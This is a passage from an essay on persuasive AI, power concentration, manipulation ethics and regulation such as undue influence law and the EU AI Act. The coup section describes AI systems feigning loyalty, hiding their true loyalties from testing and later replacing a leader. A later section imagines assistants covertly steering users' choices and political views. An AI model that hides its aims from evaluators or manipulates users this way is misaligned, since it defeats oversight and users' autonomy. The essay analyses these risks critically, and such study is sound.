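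Kunievsky's model gives a good reason to doubt that majority rule would automatically restrain someone who could change public opinion cheaply. Kunievsky did not test the model against data, so it is not evidence that any government divides people on purpose.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

A government that can ignore elections does not need a majority. *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a small group might use AI to seize power illegally. Davidson discussed it on the AXRP podcast in the episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

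Even an ordinary coup depends on a kind of persuasion. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to end up on the winning side and avoid killing each other. Plotters therefore try to make everyone expect the coup to succeed. They may capture a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or gather the generals and declare that everyone in the room has agreed. If nobody objects, each general concludes that the others support the coup.

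Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government. Hume's bold usurper relied on the same uncertainty.

Coup leaders also need people to cooperate after the coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with it. AI could make withholding cooperation less effective. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone running something that large has to convince the workers that it is at least acceptable, unless they have enough capable AI systems to do the work instead.

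Davidson makes a similar point about heads of state who gradually remove the checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela. Such leaders need an ideology their supporters can rally behind, which limits what they can do. They could replace reluctant officials with AI systems that follow instructions.

In Davidson's simplest scenario, tension with China leads the United States to rush robots into its armed forces. The president insists that they obey the commander-in-chief, just as weapons have always done what their operators wanted. Critics object that the president could use them to stage a coup, but he has enough supporters to get his way. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if 10% of the AI systems were loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

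In this scenario, the president has to persuade officials to accept the robots' chain of command, and later convince opponents that resistance is hopeless. Davidson expects him to use as little force as he can, because it helps if people still regard his government as legitimate. These efforts weaken resistance without requiring devoted followers. Persuading people to do nothing is also easier than persuading them to risk their lives in a coup.

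Davidson took early experiments, including the covert one on Reddit, as a sign that AI would be good at political manoeuvring. This is fairly weak evidence, because changing a stranger's opinion in a text debate is very different from persuading a defence ministry to give up its safeguards. He expects AI to become good at strategic planning later, since developers cannot easily give AI systems feedback on which political plans work.

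There are other reasons for doubt. Mature democracies almost never have military coups. Armed forces tend to buy technology slowly, although Hadshar worries that a slow buyer might suddenly rush to adopt AI systems before learning to vet them properly. An AI company that wanted to stage a coup would have to hide its systems' true loyalties from every later test and control hundreds of different military systems, which contractors and officials would inspect for flaws. Davidson thinks this might be impossible.

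The leader also has to trust the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report argued that anyone who replaced people with AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI to seize power for itself, because few people would be left to control it. Davidson accepts that an AI might only appear loyal, in which case he says the coup could still succeed and the AI would later replace the leader. A leader worried about this might keep people in important positions, and would then have to keep persuading them.

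### Hadshar's account of concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated without anyone seizing it. It is still fairly dispersed, since no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%. She expects coups to matter, but also wealth and what she calls "epistemic interference", the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests.

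Hadshar imagines a scenario in which, by 2032, AI companies pay most of America's federal taxes. The president wants to block a merger between the two largest, Apex and Paradox, which would give them 60% of the computing power behind American AI. A government council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that blocking the merger would lead to economic collapse and let China overtake America. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about the merger. Most of these advisers are weaker versions of the two companies' models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. The president's proposal to block it soon fails.

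This is the strongest version of the supplier route. The companies do not have to compete for attention, because people come to them with the question. They also supply the rival sources that people might use to check the answer. The scenario would be much less plausible if there were several independent suppliers, or if people had advisers they could trust to report a conflict of interest.

Money matters at least as much. Hadshar compares a country that lives off AI with one that lives off oil. A government that gets its revenue from a few companies has less reason to please its citizens, and people without jobs cannot strike. By her rough estimates, oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, and only Norway is a healthy democracy. Norway may have stayed one because it had strong institutions before it found oil, or because it depends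 on oil less. There are too few cases here to tell which explanation is right. The answer matters because, if Hadshar is right that nearly all revenue will eventually come from AI, democracies could not count on low dependence to protect them.

Qureshi's main reason for doubt was that hardly anyone wants this outcome. Ordinary voters would lose power, and so would most rich people and the AI companies that fell behind. Hadshar gave several reasons why these groups might still fail to prevent it. Events could move too fast, or people could be preoccupied with war and unemployment. Backroom deals might look like ordinary corruption until it was too late. And AI might make anyone who owned capital so rich that the most powerful could buy off potential opponents.

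These replies show how opposition could fail, but they don't show that it probably would. Hadshar agrees that if people could easily see what was happening and had nothing more urgent to worry about, they would fight it "tooth and nail".

Qureshi also pointed out that retired and unemployed people already keep the vote without contributing much to the economy. Hadshar does not expect countries like the United States to take the vote away. She imagines elections in which AI systems owned by big technology companies help choose the candidates, and the winner is whoever promises the best handouts. Voters go along with this partly because they are getting richer. That is closer to exchange than to persuasion, so much of her account would still hold even if AI were bad at persuading people.

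Qureshi asked what would happen if AI progressed more slowly. Hadshar said that existing institutions could probably cope if change continued at its usual speed, though she does not expect it to. She still worries about moderately fast progress, because some of the economic changes could happen gradually and manipulation would have more time to work.

Epistemic interference, the part of Hadshar's account that depends most on persuasion, is the least developed. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a forum post about her article, she wrote that she had found "surprisingly little analysis" of how it could happen concretely or how much it matters.

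In Kunievsky's model, rulers always need a majority, so cheap persuasion stays useful to them. Hadshar instead expects majorities to matter less as machines do more of the work. Both could be right about different periods. Persuasion would be most valuable while rulers still needed voters, soldiers and officials to cooperate, and would become less valuable as that need faded.

During that period, a persuader might not need to win over the public. Hadshar thinks smaller groups, such as journalists and judges, may be more important checks on power than the public. A few hundred people in such positions, along with the officials who decide which AI systems a government buys, could matter more than several million voters.

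## When influence takes away a person's autonomy

A leader whose ten thousand followers work for her every Saturday has power over them. Whether they have a complaint against her depends partly on how she persuaded them and whether she left them their autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) starts from the idea that autonomous agents govern themselves. On one common account, people do this when they act on reasons and values that they would endorse on reflection.

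Philosophers disagree about what endorsing involves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* compares three accounts. In Harry Frankfurt's early work, endorsing means having a desire about one's own desires, so a gambler who wishes he had no urge to gamble is not governing himself when he bets. Gary Watson focuses on whether people judge that an action makes sense given their values, and Michael Bratman focuses on whether their motives fit their policies.

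All three versions have trouble with a persuader who changes the values people reflect with. If the leader persuades a member to live on half his wages and also to prize obedience, the member will endorse his frugality whenever he thinks about it. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes two ways to respond. One allows any values, as long as people accept them on their own. The other also requires that people can revise their values in light of reasonable ones, and treats values that plainly damage someone's life as a sign that autonomy is missing. The second makes it easier to say that the devoted member lacks autonomy, but somebody then has to decide which values are reasonable. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* rejects reflection as the test. It argues that minimal tests have fatal counterexamples, that stricter ones exclude too many ordinary people, and that people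 are autonomous when they act on their deepest commitments.

If people must accept their values "on their own", it matters which kinds of influence prevent this.

### Bypassing, tricking and dominating

One answer is that influence violates autonomy when it bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation points out that hardly any real tactic bypasses reasoning completely, since someone being guilt-tripped still thinks about what to do. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which people do not notice and could not easily notice. This definition covers many more tactics, but it leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss. Counting every non-rational influence would be too broad,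 because it would include wearing a suit to an interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

Another answer is that influence takes away autonomy when the persuader deceives people or exploits a weakness. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Examples include a false belief, guilt that the situation doesn't warrant, and attention fixed on a minor point. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition also includes playing on a supposed weakness, which covers pressure that works because the target is lonely or tired. The law of undue influence addresses similar pressure. Philosophers disagree about which standards count. A preacher who terrifies people with a hell she believes in is not manipulating them by her own standards, although she may be by objective ones.

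Philip Pettit's theory of freedom concerns the persuader's power, whether or not she uses it. According to *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024), a choice is unfree if someone else can interfere with it as they please. Suppose every door in a corridor is open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them. Someone who walks through still depends on the doorkeeper's goodwill. Pettit calls this domination, and the traditional example is a slave with a kindly master.

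For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, or misrepresenting it. Giving someone honest reasons does none of these. On this view, being very persuasive is not in itself domination, but being able to mislead someone at will probably is. Pettit's theory is about social freedom, which he separates from inner failings such as weakness of will. A dominated person might still live by her own values, as long as the dominator lets her.

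### A flood of true claims

In the experiments with debaters, AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation of around 14 minutes. Suppose all of them were true and relevant, and the listener changed her mind.

Nothing here is hidden, and the listener has thought about what she read. But people in those experiments hardly noticed false claims, so many false claims might have moved her just as far. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it works through the target's rational abilities. To apply that definition, we need to know whether the persuader would have sent the same sort of message if the reasons had been bad. When the listener can't check the claims, much depends on whether the persuader has checked them. A patient, for example, often can't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, but an honest doctor does not manipulate him.

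Even if all the facts favoured one side, the listener's attention might still have gone to the wrong place by Noggle's standards. She might also give in because she is worn out. Michael Cholbi suggests that manipulation can work by exhausting people until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. There is little sign of this in the experiments, where people rated the faster AI's arguments as stronger and said they had learned more from it.

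Pettit's theory gives little reason to object as long as she can close the window and ask someone else. But it would give a strong reason to object if the same company supplied nearly everything she read about the policy and could leave out whatever it liked.

A flood of arguments can also be wrong without being manipulative. The encyclopedia entry mentions someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has asked him to stop. He is pestering her without tricking her. Honest arguments in such volume seem acceptable when the listener can slow them down, leave and hear the other side. Most participants in the experiments could end the conversation but heard no opponent.

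### An assistant that means well

Suppose an AI assistant concludes that its user would be happier in another job. Over several months, it raises the subject on his bad days and describes job openings in attractive but truthful terms. The user changes jobs and is glad he did.

Those who define manipulation as hidden influence will object most, because the user does not know that the assistant chose its timing. The analysts who followed an AI agent's coin flips were in a similar position, as most felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. Anne Barnhill's version of the trickery account is more lenient, because it covers only influence that makes people fall short in ways that are typically or probably against their interests, and this user has benefited. Massimo Renzo thinks even influence for someone's own good can be manipulation, because the manipulator may adopt the other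 person's happiness as a goal without leaving that person free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

A possible defence is that the assistant can't avoid influencing him. A surgeon describing an operation has to give a 90% survival rate, a 10% death rate, or both in some order, and patients are more likely to agree when they hear about survival. Likewise, the assistant has to mention some vacancies before others. The encyclopedia entry answers that passengers on a crowded underground train are bound to bump into each other, but this doesn't excuse one who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for his interview. The answer seems right about deliberate steering, but it leaves open which vacancy an assistant should mention first when it isn't trying to steer.

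An assistant may also steer people without anyone intending it. A company might train it to keep users satisfied, and it might learn that its suggestions work best when users are having a bad day. If manipulation requires intent, perhaps nobody has manipulated the user. Michael Klenk's definition avoids this problem because it counts influence as manipulation when the influencer doesn't care whether the method reveals reasons to the person. A company that rewarded its assistant only for results would fit that description quite well.

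Pettit's theory raises a different worry, that the supplier could change the assistant's aims at any time. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual romantic partner that asks its user what he thought of a political debate, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that companies might sell control over such systems' biases to the highest bidder, much as search engines sell advertising. A user who has had only good advice so far would still be exposed to such a change, just as the slave of a kindly master is exposed to the master changing his mind.

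But not all control is domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now keep her from drinking tonight, but he has to answer to her for how he uses the keys. A user who asks his assistant to nag him about finding another job, and who can cancel the request, is like Andrea. If another user received the same messages after merely clicking to accept a company's terms, he would not be like her, and he would have grounds for complaint that the first user lacks.

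How much people defer also matters. Landes, Francis and Everett report in the title of their 2026 paper that people defer to AI moral advice, "but not blindly". Someone who regularly overrules an assistant gives it less control than someone who never does, but people may not know what to overrule if the influence is hidden.

### A community that gladly obeys

The members of the leader's movement might have thought hard before joining, know exactly how she spends their money, and be happy to obey her. The reflection account then gives no reason to doubt their autonomy. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, argues that people can decide on reflection to take on binding obligations, or conclude that some ties are inescapable because those ties are part of who they are. The trickery account gives no reason to doubt the members' autonomy either, provided the leader has been honest.

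On Pettit's theory, there can still be a problem even when a member is happy. If the leader can expel anyone she likes, and an expelled member loses his home and friends, then he depends on her will. Pettit's "eyeball test" is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A member who has never been afraid of the leader still fails the test if her power gives him good reason to be.

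A monastery is harder to judge. On one reading of Pettit's idea, power is not arbitrary if rules that everybody knows reliably control it. An abbot who always followed the Rule of Saint Benedict would then not dominate his monks, however strict the Rule was. In *Republicanism*, Pettit discusses a community whose rules settle the smallest details of people's lives, and concedes that most of us would not want to live there. This suggests that we also value being left alone. On the other reading, power is arbitrary unless the people under it control it, directly or indirectly. The monks' freedom would then depend on what say they had over the abbot.

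One objection is that this makes domination look worse than it is, since parents have great power over their children and most children are better off for it. The usual reply is that a relationship can be valuable even if some parts of it are not. Giving children legal rights reduced their parents' power without destroying family life. Similarly, the members may gain a lot from the leader's guidance, but it is hard to see how her freedom to expel them on a whim adds to that.

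It seems a person can obey a group gladly and still be autonomous. But if members would lose nearly everything by leaving, their gladness is poor evidence of autonomy, because they have a strong motive to be glad.

### The case for persuading people

People mostly would not make up their own minds even if persuaders left them alone, though these worries can suggest otherwise. *Sophistry on steroids* (2025), by the philosopher Robin McKenna, examines the ethics of persuasive AI and starts from the fact that much of what anyone knows comes from other people. McKenna points out that rationality usually means responding well to reasons, wherever they come from. If a chatbot gives someone good arguments about taxes and she becomes less sure of her view, she has responded to new evidence. A well-informed and trustworthy friend might be a better source, but few people have such a friend for every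 subject.

Good arguments also respect the listener, who may refuse at any point. Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas define rational persuasion as getting someone to adopt an attitude only by giving them reasons. The person must adopt it because they recognise some of those reasons, and the persuader must intend all of this.

Saying nothing can be worse than trying to influence someone. Marcia Baron describes failing to offer helpful advice, or to stop a drunk guest from driving home, as a vice opposite to manipulativeness. Less scrupulous persuaders will also speak even if others stay silent. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

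Refusing to argue may even be disrespectful. According to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), popular theories hold that conspiracy beliefs satisfy psychological needs, which would make them highly resistant to evidence. Yet conversations with an AI durably reduced them. Anyone who had refused to argue with these people, thinking them beyond reason, would have underestimated them. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford makes a similar case for AI persuasion in general, citing a study in which chatbots relied most on politeness and evidence.

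Sarah Buss doubts that even manipulation takes away much of a person's autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person would not always reject manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. One reply is that people with false beliefs are worse at achieving their own ends, which is a loss of autonomy in at least one sense. Buss's argument is more convincing for flirting than for a lie that costs someone their savings.

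This is a convincing case against the view that persuasion as such violates autonomy, but it is less convincing about who controls the arguments. McKenna thinks that people reason well only if a "marketplace of arguments" supplies them with good ones on several sides, and that the few companies able to build leading AI models could flood this market. Even well-meaning companies could respect a listener in each argument they gave her and still leave her with only one side of the question.

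Allowing persuasion only for true conclusions wouldn't help much either. McKenna imagines health officials using AI to promote a new vaccine. People who think the vaccine is safe will approve and people who don't will see propaganda, so the rule would only shift their disagreement to whether the vaccine is safe.

### Being persuaded to want less

Restraint raises a further problem because someone who has stopped wanting a thing doesn't miss it. Jon Elster's best-known example of an adaptive preference is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately shaping one's own character, as people do when they train themselves to enjoy simple things. The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who have been poor for a long time learn to be satisfied with very little, which makes their contentment a bad guide to how well their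 lives are going. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore proposed judging people's situation by what they are able to do and be, such as being healthy and educated, as well as by what they say they want.

Pettit uses an argument from Isaiah Berlin to explain why adapting is not the same as becoming free. If freedom meant only that nobody blocks what one prefers, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. He isn't foolish to adapt, since he will probably be happier, but he still has a complaint against whoever locked him up without good reason, even if he no longer wishes to make it.

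By analogy, a persuader most clearly wrongs people if she closes off their options and also teaches them not to mind. An employer does this if he keeps wages low and tells his staff that money doesn't matter. Lukes thought this kind of power was the most effective, since the staff may never ask for a rise.

It is less clear whether the leader wronged the member who moved to a smaller flat, because she did not take his bigger one away. That might depend on what he knew, whether he can go back, and what she gave up herself.

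We could ask whether he would still want the smaller flat if he knew everything relevant, including who gets the money he saves. This test should catch lies and important omissions. But nobody has full information, and a vivid enough tour of a penthouse might make almost anyone discontented, even if they had never been deceived. It is also unclear whether to rely on his judgment from before he joined, when he might have been appalled by his present life, or on his judgment now, when he might pity his former self.

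Real alternatives are easier to check. If he saves half his wages for five years, he has two and a half years' wages in the bank and can move back whenever he likes. If he gives that money to the movement, he may be just as content but much less able to move back if he changes his mind. Newcomers to a monastery who gave up their property might have had real alternatives on the day they decided, but far fewer a year later.

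Whether the leader herself lives on half her income also seems important, because if she doesn't, she may be exploiting the others' restraint. This is more a test of fairness and sincerity than of autonomy. A doctor who smokes may give excellent advice about smoking, and a leader who owns nothing could still lie to her followers or keep them from leaving.

These tests help distinguish the member from someone who has freely chosen a simple life. The person who chose freely knows what she is giving up, can return to it, and is not secretly benefiting whoever recommended it. She may well have got the idea from a persuasive book, but she was not wronged just because it changed what she wants.

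A fair shared sacrifice is different because it need not change what people want. Someone who takes short showers in a drought probably still likes long ones. He gives them up for a reason he can state, and he will want to know when the dams are full. If a persuader had taught him to dislike long showers, he would have suffered less but also had less reason to ask whether the restrictions were still necessary. Removing a want can therefore be kinder than asking for a sacrifice, but it can also make the persuader harder to hold to account.

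Berlin warned that people who claim to know others' "real" interests can use that claim to justify coercion, as when someone forces a gambler to stop because he supposedly wants to. Anyone who dismisses contented people's wishes as adaptations to their circumstances could justify coercing them in the same way. Giving them information and a way out is safer than overruling them, and it leaves them free to stay as they are.

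### What persuasive AI could do to knowledge

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026) argues that widely available AI could damage the knowledge even of people who are careful about what they believe, not only of those who are persuaded. Its main premises are that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes and that it may well not be reliably truthful. The paper concludes that people would then be much less justified in trusting beliefs they formed by listening to arguments.

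Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. Someone who sees a wall that looks red normally has good reason to think it is red. If she learns that a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance is no longer much reason to think so, though she has no new evidence that the wall is white. Similarly, if she knew that AI could make almost anything convincing, finding an argument convincing would give her little reason to believe its conclusion.

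This can be put in terms of probability:

odds after being convinced = odds before × (chance of being convinced if the conclusion is true ÷ chance of being convinced if it is false)

Suppose a careful reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Human arguers convince her 60% of the time when they are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong, so if one of them convinces her, the claim is 75% likely to be true. A very persuasive AI convinces her 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, so if it convinces her, the claim is only about 51% likely to be true. She is as careful as before, but her judgement now barely helps her tell the AI's true claims from its false ones.

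The example also shows that persuasiveness alone does no damage. An AI that convinced her 95% of the time when it was right and 5% of the time when it was wrong would be an excellent teacher. The argument holds only if AI is about equally good at arguing for truths and falsehoods, so it also depends on the premise about truthfulness.

AI is not close to the numbers in the example. In the contest with debaters, more than half of the people who opposed a policy still did not support it after talking with the AI. McKenna doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people, because humans are naturally vigilant about whom they trust. But McKenna wrote when AI and humans seemed about equally persuasive, and AI has since moved opinions considerably further than champion debaters did.

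In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 participants talk repeatedly with one of four leading models about polarising subjects. They concluded that the models persuaded only susceptible people, through trust in AI and emotional appeals. This limits how many people AI would mislead, but it doesn't answer the argument about knowledge, because someone who resists every AI argument also learns nothing from the good ones.

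The premise about truthfulness currently has better support, because the models in the British experiments made many inaccurate claims. It could become false if developers improve accuracy. Even then, the doubt would stop applying only to systems that people could identify as truthful.

It is also uncertain how far the doubt would spread. A reader can check a short logical argument wherever it came from, a computer can check a mathematical proof, and a forecaster can be judged by her record. Most political and moral arguments are harder to check because they rest on facts the reader has to take on trust or on questions with no agreed way to settle them. Those arguments seem the most exposed to this doubt, even when they come from a person, since that person may have got them from an AI.

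People do not always notice their mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. It suggests that the pressure on people to hold accurate beliefs could weaken further as those beliefs matter less to their survival and success.

Hearing both sides might restore some of what the careful reader loses. If two equally persuasive AI systems argue against each other, and the one defending the truth convinces her 60% of the time, her conclusion is 60% likely to be true. That is worse than with the human arguers but much better than 51%. This works only if the truth has some advantage in the debate and she hears both sides.

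People may instead respond by distrusting arguments in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that they might become more stubborn and sceptical, and so miss out on AI's help with reasoning even where it is reliable. There is a little evidence that people are more cautious with AI: in the debates studied in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026), those who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. Tomaino, however, found that people argued back less when they thought they were talking with an AI. Being more critical helps only if people become more critical of bad arguments than of good ones.

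*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* also warns about motivated reasoning, looking for reasons to believe what one already wants to believe. A person who wants to think that his drinking is harmless now has to find the excuses himself, and they may be weak enough to bother him. A sufficiently persuasive AI could give him much more convincing ones on request, even if nobody else was trying to persuade him.

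McKenna considers another possible loss, suggested by John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill thought that people who can't answer the other side's reasons don't really understand their own view. If everyone relied on AI for summaries and arguments, a society might keep its conclusions but have nobody left who could explain them. McKenna is unsure about this, because it is not obvious why a tool that makes arguments would stop people from making their own.

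## What could limit a powerful persuader

A persuader loses power if she has to return what people gave her, if the law bans her methods, or if AI companies restrict what their models will do for her. Her audience may also learn to resist her or find someone else to listen to. Governments and companies have tried several of these limits. Most are better at protecting individuals from serious harm than at stopping anyone from gaining power.

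### Recovering a large gift

English courts can undo a gift or contract that someone made under "undue influence". In the leading case, *Allcard v Skinner*, a woman gave much of her inheritance to a religious order. According to Allen (2022), Allcard's priest introduced her to the order, the Anglican Sisters of the Poor, in 1868, when she was 26. She joined in 1870. Over the next few years, under rules of poverty and obedience, she gave its mother superior, Skinner, large sums of money and railway stock. She left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued to recover £10,171, worth about £1.35 million in 2020.

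The trial judge ruled against Allcard. He gave most weight to the time when she first learned of the order's rules, because she had then acted deliberately and with advice from her brother, a barrister. The Court of Appeal considered only two gifts of stock from 1874 and looked at her situation when she made them. By then she could not seek outside advice without Skinner's consent. The judges presumed undue influence from the two women's relationship, so Skinner had to prove that Allcard had given freely, and Skinner could not. But the court did not make Skinner return the stock, because Allcard had waited six years after leaving the order to ask for her property.

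The judges found that Skinner had put no excessive pressure on Allcard and had not used the gifts for herself. Neither fact rebutted the presumption, because the court was protecting people in such relationships rather than punishing a wrongful act. Sir Martin Nourse reminded lawyers of this in a 2002 case.

To raise the presumption of undue influence today, a claimant has to show a relationship of trust and a transaction that "calls for an explanation", such as a gift too large to put down to friendship or charity. Courts assume trust between religious advisers and their followers, doctors and patients, and solicitors and clients, but claimants in other relationships have to prove it. The recipient can then keep the gift only by showing that the giver acted with "full, free and informed thought", usually because she had independent advice.

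A court can find undue influence even when the recipients of a gift acted scrupulously. In a 2002 Australian case, a Hare Krishna follower gave the founders of a community her family home, worth $87,000, although they had told her the gift was too large. The judge still found undue influence, partly because the gift was so unwise.

An AI adviser is not on the list of relationships in which courts assume trust, but a user with months of private conversations might have little difficulty proving that they trusted it. The claim would be simplest if the money went to the adviser's supplier. If it went to a charity or candidate the adviser had recommended, a court would have to decide whether the recipient should answer for the adviser's influence. *Etridge* (2001) offers some precedent for looking beyond the person who exerted the influence, since homeowners in that case challenged guarantees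 they had given lenders for their husbands' benefit. A court would also have to decide what counts as independent advice, which probably shouldn't include advice from a second chatbot built on the same model.

The doctrine is a much weaker limit on power. It covers property, so Allcard could sue for her stock but not for her nine years of obedience. A persuader who gets £5 from each of a million people has no single gift large enough to need explaining. Followers who stay devoted don't sue, and Allen counts only five reported English cases on religious undue influence since 1900. Judges could also use the doctrine against unpopular faiths. English society was deeply suspicious of sisterhoods in Allcard's day, and Allen warns that a court might take gifts away from a religious institution without good evidence that it had exploited anyone.

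### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act bans certain methods of influence, whatever the persuader gains from them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
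3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People therefore decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation. The guidelines mention systems that pick up manipulative techniques from training data or human feedback, which could include an assistant that has learned to make its suggestions when a user is having a bad day. The Act's *Recital 29*, which explains the purpose of the ban, adds that the ban can apply even if people notice the technique but can't resist it.

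The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the ban deters anyone.

It would probably miss much of the persuasion that matters for power. The guidelines exclude "lawful persuasion", which includes giving people relevant and accurate information openly. A chatbot that won an argument with 37 true claims would fall under this exclusion if it was also open about its aims. False claims are riskier for the supplier, but the guidelines may excuse accidental errors if the supplier has warned users and built in safeguards. This excuse doesn't apply if the supplier intends the system for sensitive settings such as elections.

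Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. The guidelines mostly discuss physical, psychological and financial harm, and say that each must have a material effect on individuals. Losing £5 would hardly qualify, and neither would changing one's vote. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* similarly says that automated profiling for political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm. The guidelines do allow regulators to consider how many people a practice affects and whether it also harms society, so a large enough political operation might still be banned. But they also say the ban should be read narrowly because the fines are so high.

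### What AI companies restrict

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a potentially catastrophic ability. In the first version of its safety framework, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the highest risk level for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 on the grounds that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company will instead rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

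An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) thought this reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than, say, help with a chemical weapon. Mowshowitz was unconvinced: he agreed that society also has to respond to persuasive AI, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He also reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had generated a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a subject for research.

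The objection about testing looks weaker now that researchers have measured persuasion in thousands of conversations, though such experiments take time and money. But the old top level would not have been much of a safeguard against concentrated power, because a model could raise three times as much money as professional canvassers, as Claude did, and still fall far short of being able to convince almost anyone.

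OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the same four among the risks that EU law requires suppliers of the most advanced models to address. OpenAI may therefore have included manipulation more because of the law than because of its own judgment. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, focusing on harm "at severe scale".

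Companies can show that they meet their EU duties by following a voluntary code of practice. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

A supplier's usage policy restricts its customers but not the supplier itself. One company's limits on campaigning also can't keep AI out of politics, as the chatbots in the 2026 midterms showed. If every supplier refused to work for campaigns, the rule would favour whichever side could afford human canvassers, even though it applied equally to both.

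Suppliers could instead make their models less persuasive in general. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and message length, it was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. A supplier could apply these limits to political conversations, but users would get less information from those conversations. A persuader could also switch to a model without the limits.

### Labels and disclosed instructions

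Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell people they are talking with AI. People have a right to know this, but knowing it does little to protect them from persuasion. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message about one of four policies. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Those labelled as AI-written moved opinions 0.1 points more than unlabelled ones (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0) and about 1 point less than those attributed to a human expert, a difference that could easily be chance.

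Some earlier research seems to conflict with this. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people's ratings of an argument don't reliably predict whether it changes their minds, so a label might lower the rating without reducing the argument's effect on their views.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether revealing a chatbot's aim helps. In their study, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it to use facts and evidence and to hide its aim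 of persuading.

| What people saw | Average change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" notice | 13.1 |
| The notice and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The plain notice probably failed because it added no new information. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked with a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. People who saw the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for it. They did not end the conversation sooner, but everyone had to complete two exchanges, whereas a real voter could have left at once.

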